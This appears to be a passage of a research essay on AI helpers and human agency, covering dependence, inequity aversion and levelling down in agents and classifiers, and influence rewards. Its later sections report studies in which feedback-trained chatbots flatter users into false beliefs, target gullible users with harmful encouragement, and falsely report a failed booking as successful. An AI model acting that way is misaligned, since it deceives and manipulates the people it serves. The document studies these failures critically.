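People may even prefer help that weakens their own judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, looking for ones that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations but were considerably more common in those about relationships and lifestyle. In some, Claude wrote entire personal messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Users rated the riskier conversations more highly. The study didn't test what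 users could do afterwards, so it doesn't measure lost competence. But even apart from the problem of chatbots flattering people, the ratings give a reason to doubt that rewarding an AI for users' approval would correct the flaws in rewarding it for success.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues, much more broadly, that an AI system could do everything people intend and still leave them with little agency. It defines agency as people's power to control their present and future goals, which requires being able to predict the effects of their actions and to change the world. It argues that a system can satisfy people's intentions more easily by shaping those intentions and narrowing the options people consider. People can still feel in control while this happens, because that feeling is a poor guide to how much control they have.

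They support this with simulations of people who learn from the results of actions that an AI recommends. The AI changed the simulated people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. The simulations show that small, repeated influences can add up, but not that real people respond this way. The general claim that AI systems will converge on reducing agency is also too strong, since a helper scored by a goal it can't change has no incentive to try to change it. Dependence is easier to produce, because the helper only has to ignore the person's competence.

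Mitelut and colleagues conclude that designers should make preserving agency a separate objective and penalize its loss. This would address the omission in the coaching example if designers could measure agency well enough. They also argue that AI systems must increasingly measure it, because people will be unable to foresee the effects of very capable systems. People would then depend on the helper to detect when they had become too dependent on it.

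### A coding assistant that leaves decisions to people

Some designers have tried to limit what the helper does instead of measuring what the person can do. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to complete the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

They started from existing programs and used a language model to estimate how likely each possible continuation was. From any point in a program, the assistant learned to suggest the longest stretch of the real continuation for which

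−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η

where η is a threshold that the designer sets. At η = 4, the assistant keeps going as long as the whole continuation has a probability above 1 in 16. Boilerplate code stays above this limit for many words, while a choice between two quite different methods can quickly take it below.

Ellis and colleagues justify the method with effective empowerment, which is low when a person's actions are predictable. Writing predictable text therefore gives a programmer little empowerment, so the assistant can write it instead. But a point of high uncertainty need not be an important decision. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict yet make no difference to what the program does.

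They compared this assistant with an untrained version of the same model that stopped after at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Eighteen people worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

| | Trained to stop at decisions | Stops after 20 tokens |
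|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. The differences in the last two rows may partly explain them, because people might prefer fewer and shorter suggestions regardless of where those suggestions stop.

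The study measured preference and use but not skill. Participants worked alone only at the start, so we don't know whether either assistant left them better or worse at programming. A final problem without an assistant would have tested this. An assistant that leaves decisions to people may preserve their control over the program without preserving their skill. Beginners may need to write boilerplate many times before they can make those decisions well, even though experts find it a chore.

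### When dependence is a harm

People often rely on tools and on one another, usually for good reasons. Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software freed accountants from raw calculation to work on better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Someone spending three days in Japan may sensibly use a translation app instead of learning Japanese. A person who can't walk may need the robot to carry them down the hallway, and coaching would be useless or insulting. Learning one skill also takes time away from learning others, so a helper that coached people in everything would leave them little time for what they care about.

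Low competence without the helper is therefore harmful only when the person is likely to need the skill, can't recover it or find a substitute in time, and would have kept or gained it with a better kind of help. Even a small chance of needing it can be enough if the stakes are high. Bastani and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which recommended that pilots minimize their use of autopilot so that they would have the skills to fly safely when it failed. Few people need the same protection against a broken calculator, because they can usually find another.

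People can also need a skill while the helper is working, because someone has to notice its mistakes. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind in this ability. As helpers become more accurate, people need to correct them less often, so they get less practice. Dependence also weakens people's bargaining position. A company can more easily raise the price of a helper, or change what the helper does, if customers can no longer work without it.

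Sometimes the person wants to learn the skill. A student practises algebra to learn it, so a worksheet completed by a chatbot does little to help. A parent who needs to check a bill before the shop closes may want only the answer. Both might type the same question, and rewarding the helper for success gives it no reason to find out whether the user wants to learn.

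## Inequity aversion and levelling down

A tutoring program rewarded for pupils' success will spend its time on the pupils it can help most easily, and the rest may fall further behind. Designers who want to prevent this often add a penalty for inequality. But the program can also shrink the gap between pupils by giving the best ones worse explanations. Reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off while nobody gains is called levelling down.

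### When destruction pays

Most learning agents with an aversion to inequality use a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain why people in experiments reject unfair offers and share money with strangers. If r₁ to r_N are the payoffs of N agents, agent i's utility is

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where both sums run over the other agents. The weight α penalizes having less than others, which resembles envy, and β penalizes having more, which resembles guilt.

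Suppose there are two agents and the other one is ahead. The envious agent can spend c to destroy d of the other's payoff, which leaves the other still ahead. Its own payoff falls by c and the gap shrinks by d − c, so its utility changes by

−c + α(d − c) = αd − (1 + α)c

The agent gains by giving up c units to destroy d units when d/c > (1 + α)/α. For each unit it gives up, it must destroy more than 1.2 units at α = 5 and more than 11 at α = 0.1. For any positive α, the agent gains if it can destroy enough per unit given up.

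An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by destroying some of its own payoff. Destroying b units changes its utility by −b + βb, which is a gain if β is above 1. With payoffs of 10 and 4 and β = 1.5, the agent's utility is 10 − 1.5 × 6 = 1, and destroying 6 units raises it to 4. Giving units to the other agent would raise its utility more, because each unit given closes the gap by two, so giving is worthwhile whenever β is above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt kept β below 1 because they found it implausible that people would throw money away just to reduce their lead.

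Both of these agents incur a loss themselves when they destroy something. An outside allocator, such as a helper that distributes tutoring but receives none, does not. If its score is −|r₁ − r₂|, taking one unit from the richer person improves the score exactly as much as giving one to the poorer person. The helper will therefore level down whenever that is even slightly easier than helping, and withdrawing a service is usually easier than improving one.

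Measuring inequality relative to the average doesn't solve this. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained ten agents to chase ghosts in a game like Pac-Man, where each catch made an agent bigger and faster. With one training method, the least successful agent caught 79 ghosts and the most successful 94. With another, the figures were 23 and 26. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 0.06 in both cases. The agents' reward also counted the average catch, and the second method did badly because it made learning harder. But a score based only on equality would have been the same for both results.

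### Envy and guilt in simulated orchards

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted the formula to games that last many steps. Agents collect rewards at different moments, so comparing them at a single step would mean little. Each agent therefore compares running totals in which old rewards fade:

e_i(t) = γλ · e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t)

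Here γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how slowly past rewards fade. The agent's own reward still enters the utility as r_i, but the two penalties use e instead of r.

This makes the weights stronger than they look. If γλ is 0.95, for example, one apple adds about 20 to the comparisons in total, spread over many steps. A guilt weight of 0.05 then works roughly like β = 1 in the original formula, the point where an agent starts to benefit from throwing away its own payoff. The paper's best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

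Groups of five agents played two games in which each apple gives a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, so each agent earns more if the others do the clearing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and an area stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can fire a beam that lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

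Selfish agents did badly in both games. Guilt solved Cleanup. When all five agents had it, two of them regularly cleared waste. An agent penalized for being ahead could reduce the penalty most quickly by cleaning, because this produced apples for the others. Envy did not help, since a fine can stop an agent from doing something but doesn't teach it to clean.

In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but envy helped a lot, even when only one agent in five had it. The envious agent fined those who took too much. Under the original formula with α = 5, an agent that is behind all four other players gains by harming one of them if that player loses more than 4.8 times what the agent loses (d/c > 4.8). The fining beam's ratio is 50, so an agent four apples behind each of the others would gain by fining any one of them.

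When one agent fires, both agents lose and nobody gains, which is levelling down. But over the whole game, the fines discouraged over-harvesting, so more apples grew back and the group earned more than selfish agents did, even after subtracting the fines. Hughes and colleagues still call the result grossly inefficient because the fines used up so much of the harvest. The benefit disappeared when they delayed the inequality penalty, so the fines seem to have worked because envy arose just as others were taking too much.

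They also found levelling down with no such benefit. In a simpler game, two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent had a button that removed all the apples its neighbour had not yet eaten. Selfish agents never pressed it, but envious ones did, although they gained no apples and the neighbour had done nothing that needed correcting. Pressing the button carried no penalty, so by the formula any α above zero makes it worthwhile.

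People do similar things. Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001) let participants in a laboratory pay to burn one another's money. Most did, and many still did when it cost them a quarter of the amount they destroyed. Many of them also seemed to care whether the other person deserved the money, a factor the Fehr–Schmidt formula leaves out.

The formula also leaves out who did the work. In Cleanup, an agent that cleared waste and one that only ate apples are treated the same if they earned the same reward. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied each agent's reward in the comparisons by an estimate of how much that agent had changed its surroundings. Total rewards were 54% higher in Cleanup and 39% higher in Harvest than with ordinary inequity aversion, and also higher than with influence rewards. However, the change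 favours free-riders. An idle agent's earnings count for less, so the other agents receive a larger penalty for being ahead of it and work harder. The change therefore improves cooperation but does not capture what people mean by desert.

### Agents with unequal opportunities

In these games the agents were identical, so a difference in rewards usually reflected a difference in behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) instead used a version of Harvest in which five agents earned 0.5 for each apple and five earned 1.5. The beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it.

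With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving. The high-reward agents then took all the remaining apples. The penalty left the low-reward agents with less than they could have earned by ignoring it.

The researchers also tried a reward for keeping the ratio of an agent's own reward to the others' average close to one. Low-reward and high-reward agents then fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, which suggests that the low-reward agents were aiming at them. This is probably learned levelling down, but not purely, because removing a competitor also leaves more apples for the shooter.

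Demir and colleagues propose comparing how well each agent is doing within its own range:

ê_i = (e_i − e_i^min)/(e_i^max − e_i^min)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest running totals the agent has had so far. An agent that earns 0.5 per apple is then treated as equal to one that earns 1.5 if both are at their highest totals so far. With this change and two others, the difference in time out of the game disappeared and the agents harvested more sustainably.

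The repair suits games where the designer wants to tell cooperation from defection. It is much less suitable for a helper that cares for people, because it treats the underlying inequality as fair. A disabled man who has never been able to leave his house would score the maximum on his best day indoors, and a helper could keep his score high by never showing him anything better.

Unequal stakes can also change how agents behave, even when they have no such reward. In a market game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language-model agents acted even-handedly when the difference in what they stood to gain was small, but switched abruptly to selfish play when it was large. Testing a system with equal agents could therefore make it look fairer than it would be among unequal ones.

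### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether levelling down achieves anything good at all. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, separates telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, from deontic egalitarians, who think it is unjust. The levelling-down objection is aimed at the telic view:

1. Inequality is bad in itself.
2. If so, removing an inequality always makes the world better in at least one respect.
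3. Blinding everyone who can see would remove the inequality between sighted and blind people without benefiting anybody.
4. So blinding them would make the world better in one respect.
5. But it would not make the world better in any respect.

The last two claims contradict each other, so the objector concludes that the first is false. Arneson (2014) applies the same argument to a narrower view, on which inequality is bad only if the worse-off are not responsible for it. The narrower view has the same problem, since most blind people are not responsible for their blindness.

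Larry Temkin, a leading defender of the telic view, argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. He attacks its fifth step. According to Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Temkin thinks the appeal of this step depends on a principle he calls the Slogan, which says that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for somebody. If the Slogan is false, blinding people could be better in one respect even though nobody gains.

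Temkin objects that the Slogan would also rule out other values, including freedom, rights, virtue and desert. Suppose a murderer escapes detection and lives happily to 90. Many people think it would have been better if he had been less happy, even if nobody had benefited. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* replies that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights matter because of how they affect people, while the value of equality of outcome can't be explained that way. The value of desert seems harder to explain by its effects on people, so anyone who shares the intuition about the murderer has a reason to doubt the Slogan.

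Most egalitarians reply more simply that equality matters but isn't the only thing that matters. They can accept that blinding people would be better in one respect but far worse overall. Parfit (2012) thinks this concedes too much. In his view, a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better, and it is implausible that mass blindness would be better in any respect.

This dispute matters less for designers, because a helper acts on the total score. Suppose its score for two people is

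W = r₁ + r₂ − λ|r₁ − r₂|

where λ is the weight on equality. Cutting the richer person's payoff by one unit changes the score by −1 + λ, so the helper never levels down if λ is below 1. It doesn't matter that the equality term improves, since the loss of payoff always outweighs it. But the protection depends entirely on the weight. At λ = 1.1, the same helper would cut the richer person's payoff until the two were level.

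Parfit offers the priority view as an alternative. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, whether or not others have more. Parfit (1997) discusses an example of Thomas Nagel's in which a parent can give a large benefit to a healthy child or a smaller one to a child who is worse off, and it is more urgent to help the second. Egalitarianism and the priority view both favour the worse-off child, but on the priority view there is nothing good about harming the healthy one. Temkin (2003), in *Equality, priority or what?*, argues that the priority view is no substitute for egalitarianism because it gives no weight to how people compare with one another, which is what concerns egalitarians.

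### Levelling down in fair classifiers

Some software that engineers use to make decisions fairer already levels down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) imagine a program that classifies patients as being at high or low risk of lung cancer, and that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers can move some Black patients with uncertain risk into the high-risk group, which leads to some needless scans but catches more cancers. If a gap remains, they can close it by moving some white patients into the low-risk group, but the program then misses more cancers among white patients without helping any Black patient.

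Many fairness methods raise one group's rate and lower the other's, because requiring equal rates doesn't set how high the rates should be. A classifier that detects every cancer meets the requirement, and so does one that detects none. Engineers usually choose the most accurate classifier that meets it. Changing the classifier's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these, so moving both rates equalizes them with the least loss of accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law.

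They ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell. Standard reports give only the difference between groups, so an engineer could not tell from one who had gained or lost. This isn't levelling down in the strict sense, since one group gained, but they argue that the other group's loss was unnecessary. To show this, they required each group's rate to reach a minimum instead of requiring equality. On a standard income dataset, women's rate of favourable decisions then rose to equal men's while men's stayed the same. Accuracy was lower, because this meant changing decisions the classifier had made with higher confidence.

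Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested fairness methods on photographs of celebrities' faces in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. Nearly all the existing methods lowered accuracy for every group, including the worst-off. Large image networks make almost no errors on their training pictures, so error rates there are already nearly equal across groups and a fairness penalty has little to correct. On new pictures, the methods reduced the gap between groups mainly by making the network less accurate. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes the extreme case, a classifier that guesses at random, which is perfectly fair but useless.

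The result doesn't hold everywhere. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks using tables of data about people, such as credit and criminal records. Disadvantaged groups generally gained while advantaged groups lost. When the researchers applied the best available method only to the disadvantaged groups, those groups still gained and the advantaged groups lost nothing. The share of people receiving a favourable decision was only about one percentage point higher than when the method was applied to everyone. So the losses were avoidable here too, although a bank with a fixed number of loans would still have to turn down someone else for each extra person it approved.

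Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. In Oregon, Benton County stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry, as a step toward extending marriage to them. The city of Jackson, Mississippi closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents share them. Both treated everyone equally by taking something away, so both would get the same equality score. They differ in what they were meant to lead to, as with the fines in Harvest. A classifier that changes labels to equalize two numbers has no further purpose.

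### Scores that rise when anyone gains

Levelling down lowers some people's payoffs and raises nobody's, so a score that never falls when somebody gains can never favour it. The Fehr–Schmidt utility does fall whenever someone who is already ahead gains more. Several other ways of combining payoffs avoid this and still favour the worse-off.

Maximin counts only the lowest payoff. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the next lowest, and so on. Generalized Gini welfare ranks people from worst-off to best-off and adds up their payoffs with weights that shrink along the ranking but stay positive. The W in the previous example is a case of this when λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1/3, the worse-off person gets twice the weight of the other. The priority view suggests adding up a function of each payoff that rises more and more slowly, such as the logarithm. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate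 of people's power also rises with each person's power.

Suppose Ann has 10 and Ben has 4. The table compares leaving them alone with three changes.

| Score | Ann 10, Ben 4 | Ann 4, Ben 4 | Ann 7, Ben 6 | Ann 4.1, Ben 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality alone | −6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Maximin | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Leximin (rank) | 3rd | 4th | 1st | 2nd |
| Generalized Gini, Ben's payoff doubled | 18 | 12 | 19 | 12.3 |
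| Sum of logarithms (base 2) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

Only the objective that values equality alone favors cutting Ann's payoff to 4. Maximin is indifferent, so a helper that used it might make the cut by accident or because doing so was easier. The other three objectives reject the cut. They would also accept Ann giving up 3 so that Ben can gain 2, except for W at λ = 0, which is just the sum of payoffs.

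In the last column, maximin and leximin both favor taking 5.9 from Ann to give Ben 0.1, and would do so even if a thousand people in Ann's position each lost 5.9. Generalized Gini and the sum of logarithms score that trade as a loss, but they allow losses to the worst-off if others gain enough. If generalized Gini counts Ben's payoff twice, taking 1 from him is worthwhile when Ann gains 3. Under the sum of logarithms, a gain of 3 would not be enough, but 4 would.

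Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a classifier by its accuracy on the worst-off group, a maximin criterion. When they divided people into four groups and generated extra training images for whichever group was doing worst, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, a trade-off many people would accept.

A score that ranks outcomes sensibly can still be hard to learn from. Jiang and Lu trained four agents to share a resource that only one could use at a time. The table gives the share of time agents spent using it.

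| What the agents learned from | All agents together | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own reward | 96% | 0% | 88% |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 4% | 35% |
| Maximin | 47% | 7% | 16% |
| Jiang and Lu's method | 90% | 18% | 28% |

The maximin agents left the resource idle more than half the time, because each agent has little influence over the lowest reward in the group and so can learn little from it. In the ghost game they did worse than agents moving at random. Jiang and Lu instead rewarded each agent for a high group average and for keeping its own reward close to that average, and trained it to switch between a selfish policy and several others. The worst-off agent did far better than under maximin, so the maximin agents did badly mostly because their objective was hard to learn from, not because it protected the worst-off.

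These scores also protect Ann only if Ben's payoff leaves out his envy. Suppose a helper measures satisfaction, and Ben's satisfaction follows the Fehr–Schmidt formula with α = 5. While Ann has 10, his satisfaction is 4 − 5 × 6 = −26. Cutting her payoff to 4 raises his satisfaction to 4, so the cut now scores higher under maximin, leximin and even a plain sum. This is arguably no longer levelling down, because Ben gains. A designer who doesn't want to reward envy still can't simply ignore how people feel about inequality, since it can also cause stigma and a loss of self-respect, which Mittelstadt and colleagues count as real harms. Someone who resents a neighbour's good luck may report the same dissatisfaction as someone whose neighbours treat him as inferior.

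## Rewards for influence and the step to manipulation

A penalty for inequality works only if agents can see one another's earnings, and in an orchard, actions are easier to see than earnings. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) therefore gave agents an extra reward for changing one another's actions, regardless of how this affected anyone's payoff. The researchers expected agents that affect one another to become better at coordinating.

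### How the influence reward works

After each action, agent k simulates the other actions it could have taken and predicts how agent j would have responded to each. The average of these predictions describes how j would act without taking k into account. The further j's response to k's real action departs from that average, the larger k's reward:

c_k = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ Σ_ã p(a_j | ã, s_j) · p(ã | s_j) ]

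Here a_k is the action k took, ã runs over all the actions k could have taken, and s_j is the situation as j sees it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent's total reward is αe + βc, where e is its ordinary reward, such as apples, and α and β are weights.

Suppose an app can tell a hiker that the bridge ahead is out or that it is sound, and gives the two messages equally often. She takes the long way round 90% of the time after a warning and 10% of the time after an all-clear, so on average she takes it half the time. A warning then earns the app

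0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

and an all-clear earns the same. If she took the long way half the time whatever the app told her, it would earn nothing. Jaques and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. It is therefore a kind of empowerment in which the thing under control is another agent.

### Apples and symbols

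Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the influence reward with groups of five agents playing Cleanup and Harvest, the orchard games in which Hughes and colleagues had tested envy and guilt. In the first version, the program calculated influence directly from the other agents' policies. In the second, agents earned the reward by sending messages. In the third, each agent learned its own model of the others' behavior and used it to estimate its influence. The table gives each group's total reward at the end of training.

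| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for their own apples | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions, estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

Every version did better than ordinary agents in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The influence figures come from the best settings found in a search, with five runs each. For Harvest, the researchers discarded runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer competitor makes the group's total misleadingly high.

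In one Cleanup group, only one agent, the influencer, received the influence reward. The others wandered while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple. An agent that couldn't see the apple could infer from the influencer's movement that one was there. When the influencer stood still, an agent cleaning the river could tell that nothing had grown yet. The influencer had gained influence by becoming informative, and Jaques and colleagues compare its movements to the dance bees use to signal food.

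In the message version, each agent broadcast one of a few symbols at every step. The symbols had no meaning at first. Training rewarded agents for influence when they chose symbols, but only for apples when they chose actions. In Cleanup, the best results came when apples did not count toward the reward for symbols. Influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, and in those steps a speaker's symbol carried information about what the listener did next.

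Jaques and colleagues attribute the success to the listener's freedom to ignore symbols. Training favours reacting to a symbol only when this brings the listener more apples, so a speaker has to send something useful to have any influence. To support this, they compared 100 training runs with different settings and found that agents more open to influence earned more (a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). The correlation is weaker evidence than the argument, since runs that went well for other reasons might have produced both better listeners and more apples.

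### The same score for a warning and a lie

The app's warning may save the hiker's life if the bridge is out, but wastes her afternoon if the bridge is sound. The app earns 0.53 bits either way. It would earn the same reward by sending her to a broken bridge with an all-clear, because the formula includes her choice but not what happens to her afterwards.

Actions can be worse than messages in this respect, because the other agent can't always ignore them. Standing in someone's way or fining them changes what they do next. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way. In a small test, they shut one agent in a box that another could open. The influence reward led the free agent to open it in 88% of rounds, while an ordinary agent never did. The same formula would probably also reward an agent for shutting a free one in, so an agent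 that opens the box may only look kind.

Game designers have rewarded both friendly and enemy characters for influence over the player. The companion that preceded Salge and Polani's robot combined this influence with the player's empowerment. Jaques and colleagues describe a later enemy, designed by Guckelsberger and colleagues, that maximized its influence over the player while minimizing the player's empowerment. Both objectives included influence, but they treated the player's empowerment differently, and that determined whether the character helped or opposed the player.

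Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, note that the influence reward does not depend on whether the effect benefits anyone. Their altruistic agents instead maximize another agent's empowerment, so they are rewarded when that agent gains control over its own future rather than when it reacts to them. This altruistic reward has all of empowerment's problems with commitment, but it at least refers to something the other agent has.

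### What the freedom to ignore guarantees

Jaques and colleagues argue that a speaker rewarded for influencing a listener through messages has nothing to gain from sending unreliable ones, because it would lose influence over time. Their argument requires that the listener can learn to ignore messages that don't help it, and that the two agents meet repeatedly. They add that it may not hold when agents meet only once.

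Even when both conditions hold, the argument proves less than it seems to. Suppose the bridge is out one day in ten, and the hiker loses 1 unit of utility by taking the long way and 20 by walking to a broken bridge. Without the app, she would do best to take the long way every day. For simplicity, suppose she always follows the app as long as doing so is worthwhile for her.

| When the app warns her | Influence per day | Her average cost per day |
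|---|---|---|
| Only when the bridge is out | 0.47 bits | 0.1 |
| When it is out, and on 4 in 9 other days | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| At random, on half of all days | 1 bit, then 0 once she ignores it | 1.5, then 1 |

Random warnings fail, as Jaques and colleagues predict. But the app in the second row more than doubles its influence by raising false alarms, and she should keep listening to it even if she knows exactly what it is doing. One warning in five is true, so she would lose 4 on average by ignoring a warning and loses 1 by obeying it. Because she is free to ignore the app, she is guaranteed to be better off with it than without it. The app can still be dishonest, though, and an honest one would reduce her losses by four fifths.

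Real people are also easier to manipulate than the agents in the orchard. A hiker who turns back because of a false warning about a bridge never finds out that the bridge was sound. Many speakers, such as swindlers, meet their listeners only once, so they lose little if those listeners stop trusting them. The orchard's symbols gave the listener nothing by themselves, whereas people enjoy some messages, such as praise, as soon as they hear them, even if acting on them turns out badly.

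Repeated conversations can even make matters worse, as *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows with a model. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. In the model, a perfectly rational user is unsure whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round, she voices an opinion in line with her current belief, and the chatbot replies with one of two relevant facts. Sixty percent of all such facts point toward the truth. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks the fact that best supports the opinion she just voiced.

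Suppose the chatbot always flatters but never invents anything. When she voices the false opinion, the chatbot can find a true fact that supports it 64% of the time, because only one of the two facts has to point that way. If she thinks the chatbot is impartial, each such fact multiplies the odds she gives the false belief by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she is 99% sure of it once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it. As her belief grows, she voices it more often and hears more support for it.

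In simulations of 100 rounds, a chatbot that always flattered and could invent facts left half of its users 99% sure of a falsehood at some point. Limiting it to true facts made this rarer but did not eliminate it. Telling the user that the chatbot might be flattering her did not eliminate it either, even though she then estimated how often it did so and adjusted for it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult, so the model probably exaggerates the danger for people who do. But Chandra and colleagues also cite two men who came to suspect their chatbots of flattery during long delusional episodes but kept spiralling.

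### An honest adviser and a manipulator

The app with the false alarms seems manipulative, and the agent whose movements revealed the apples doesn't. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four dimensions along which such cases can differ:

- Incentive: influencing the person raises the score the system receives in training.
- Intent: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This requires no claim about consciousness.
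- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted.

They don't combine these into a single formula, because each is hard to measure and philosophers disagree about which are essential. Together, these still give a usable test.

Suppose designers reward an AI adviser whenever a man with high blood pressure takes his pills. The adviser tells him it is trying to get him to take them, gives him accurate evidence on the benefits and side effects, and persuades him. It has an incentive to influence him, and plausibly intent too, since it would change its arguments if the first ones failed. But it hides nothing about its method, and he is better off. Carroll and colleagues would call this persuasion, because he knows about the influence and accepts it.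 If he knew about it but had no acceptable alternative, they would call it coercion.

Now suppose the adviser tells him only about people who had strokes after stopping their pills. Every story is true, but he doesn't know that the adviser chose them to frighten him. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone keeps a traveller off a plane by mentioning recent crashes. An adviser can therefore manipulate someone while saying only true things. Chandra and colleagues' truthful chatbot misleads its user in the same way.

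Harm is the most awkward of the four. If the adviser lied about the man's test results and the lie got him to take pills he needed, the man would be better off, so on this definition there would be no harm. Many people would still call the lie manipulation. Carroll and colleagues mention the reply that bypassing someone's judgement is itself a harm, but a designer who accepts it has to decide how to weigh that harm against a stroke.

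Covertness best separates the honest adviser from the others, although critics dispute what has to be hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against linking the two too closely. That seems right, since some people know that a chatbot is flattering them and are still swayed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that is hidden from the user. By that definition, what the owner earns matters as well as the adviser's method. If a drug company secretly paid the owner for each prescription, the objective would be hidden even if the adviser's arguments were sound.

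An influence reward directly provides the incentive, and training tends to produce behaviour that adapts to whatever influences the listener. The reward does not measure covertness or harm, the two dimensions that distinguish the honest adviser from a manipulator, so both receive the same score if they change the man's behaviour equally.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Companies have trained chatbots on users' reactions, but they have rewarded approval rather than influence, and a reply can earn approval without having any influence. Suppose a man has decided to leave his job and would do so 90% of the time whatever a chatbot told him. Telling him he is right earns a thumbs-up but no influence reward, because it doesn't change the odds that he leaves. An influence reward might even discourage such flattery and favour starting arguments instead. So evidence about flattering chatbots can't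 show how a chatbot trained on influence would behave. It can show whether training on people's reactions leads chatbots to use harmful ways of getting those reactions, and whether people learn to discount messages that don't serve their interests.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The model learned to give such replies within a few rounds of training.

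The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way, while the rest preferred sound advice. Encouraging everyone or no one would have lost the approval of one group, so a model had to tell the two groups apart to score highest. The model learned to pick out the susceptible users from hints in their descriptions, such as signs that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and treated everyone else properly. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, it scored no worse than before training.

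In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the chatbot's test scores but also helped little in the therapy setting.

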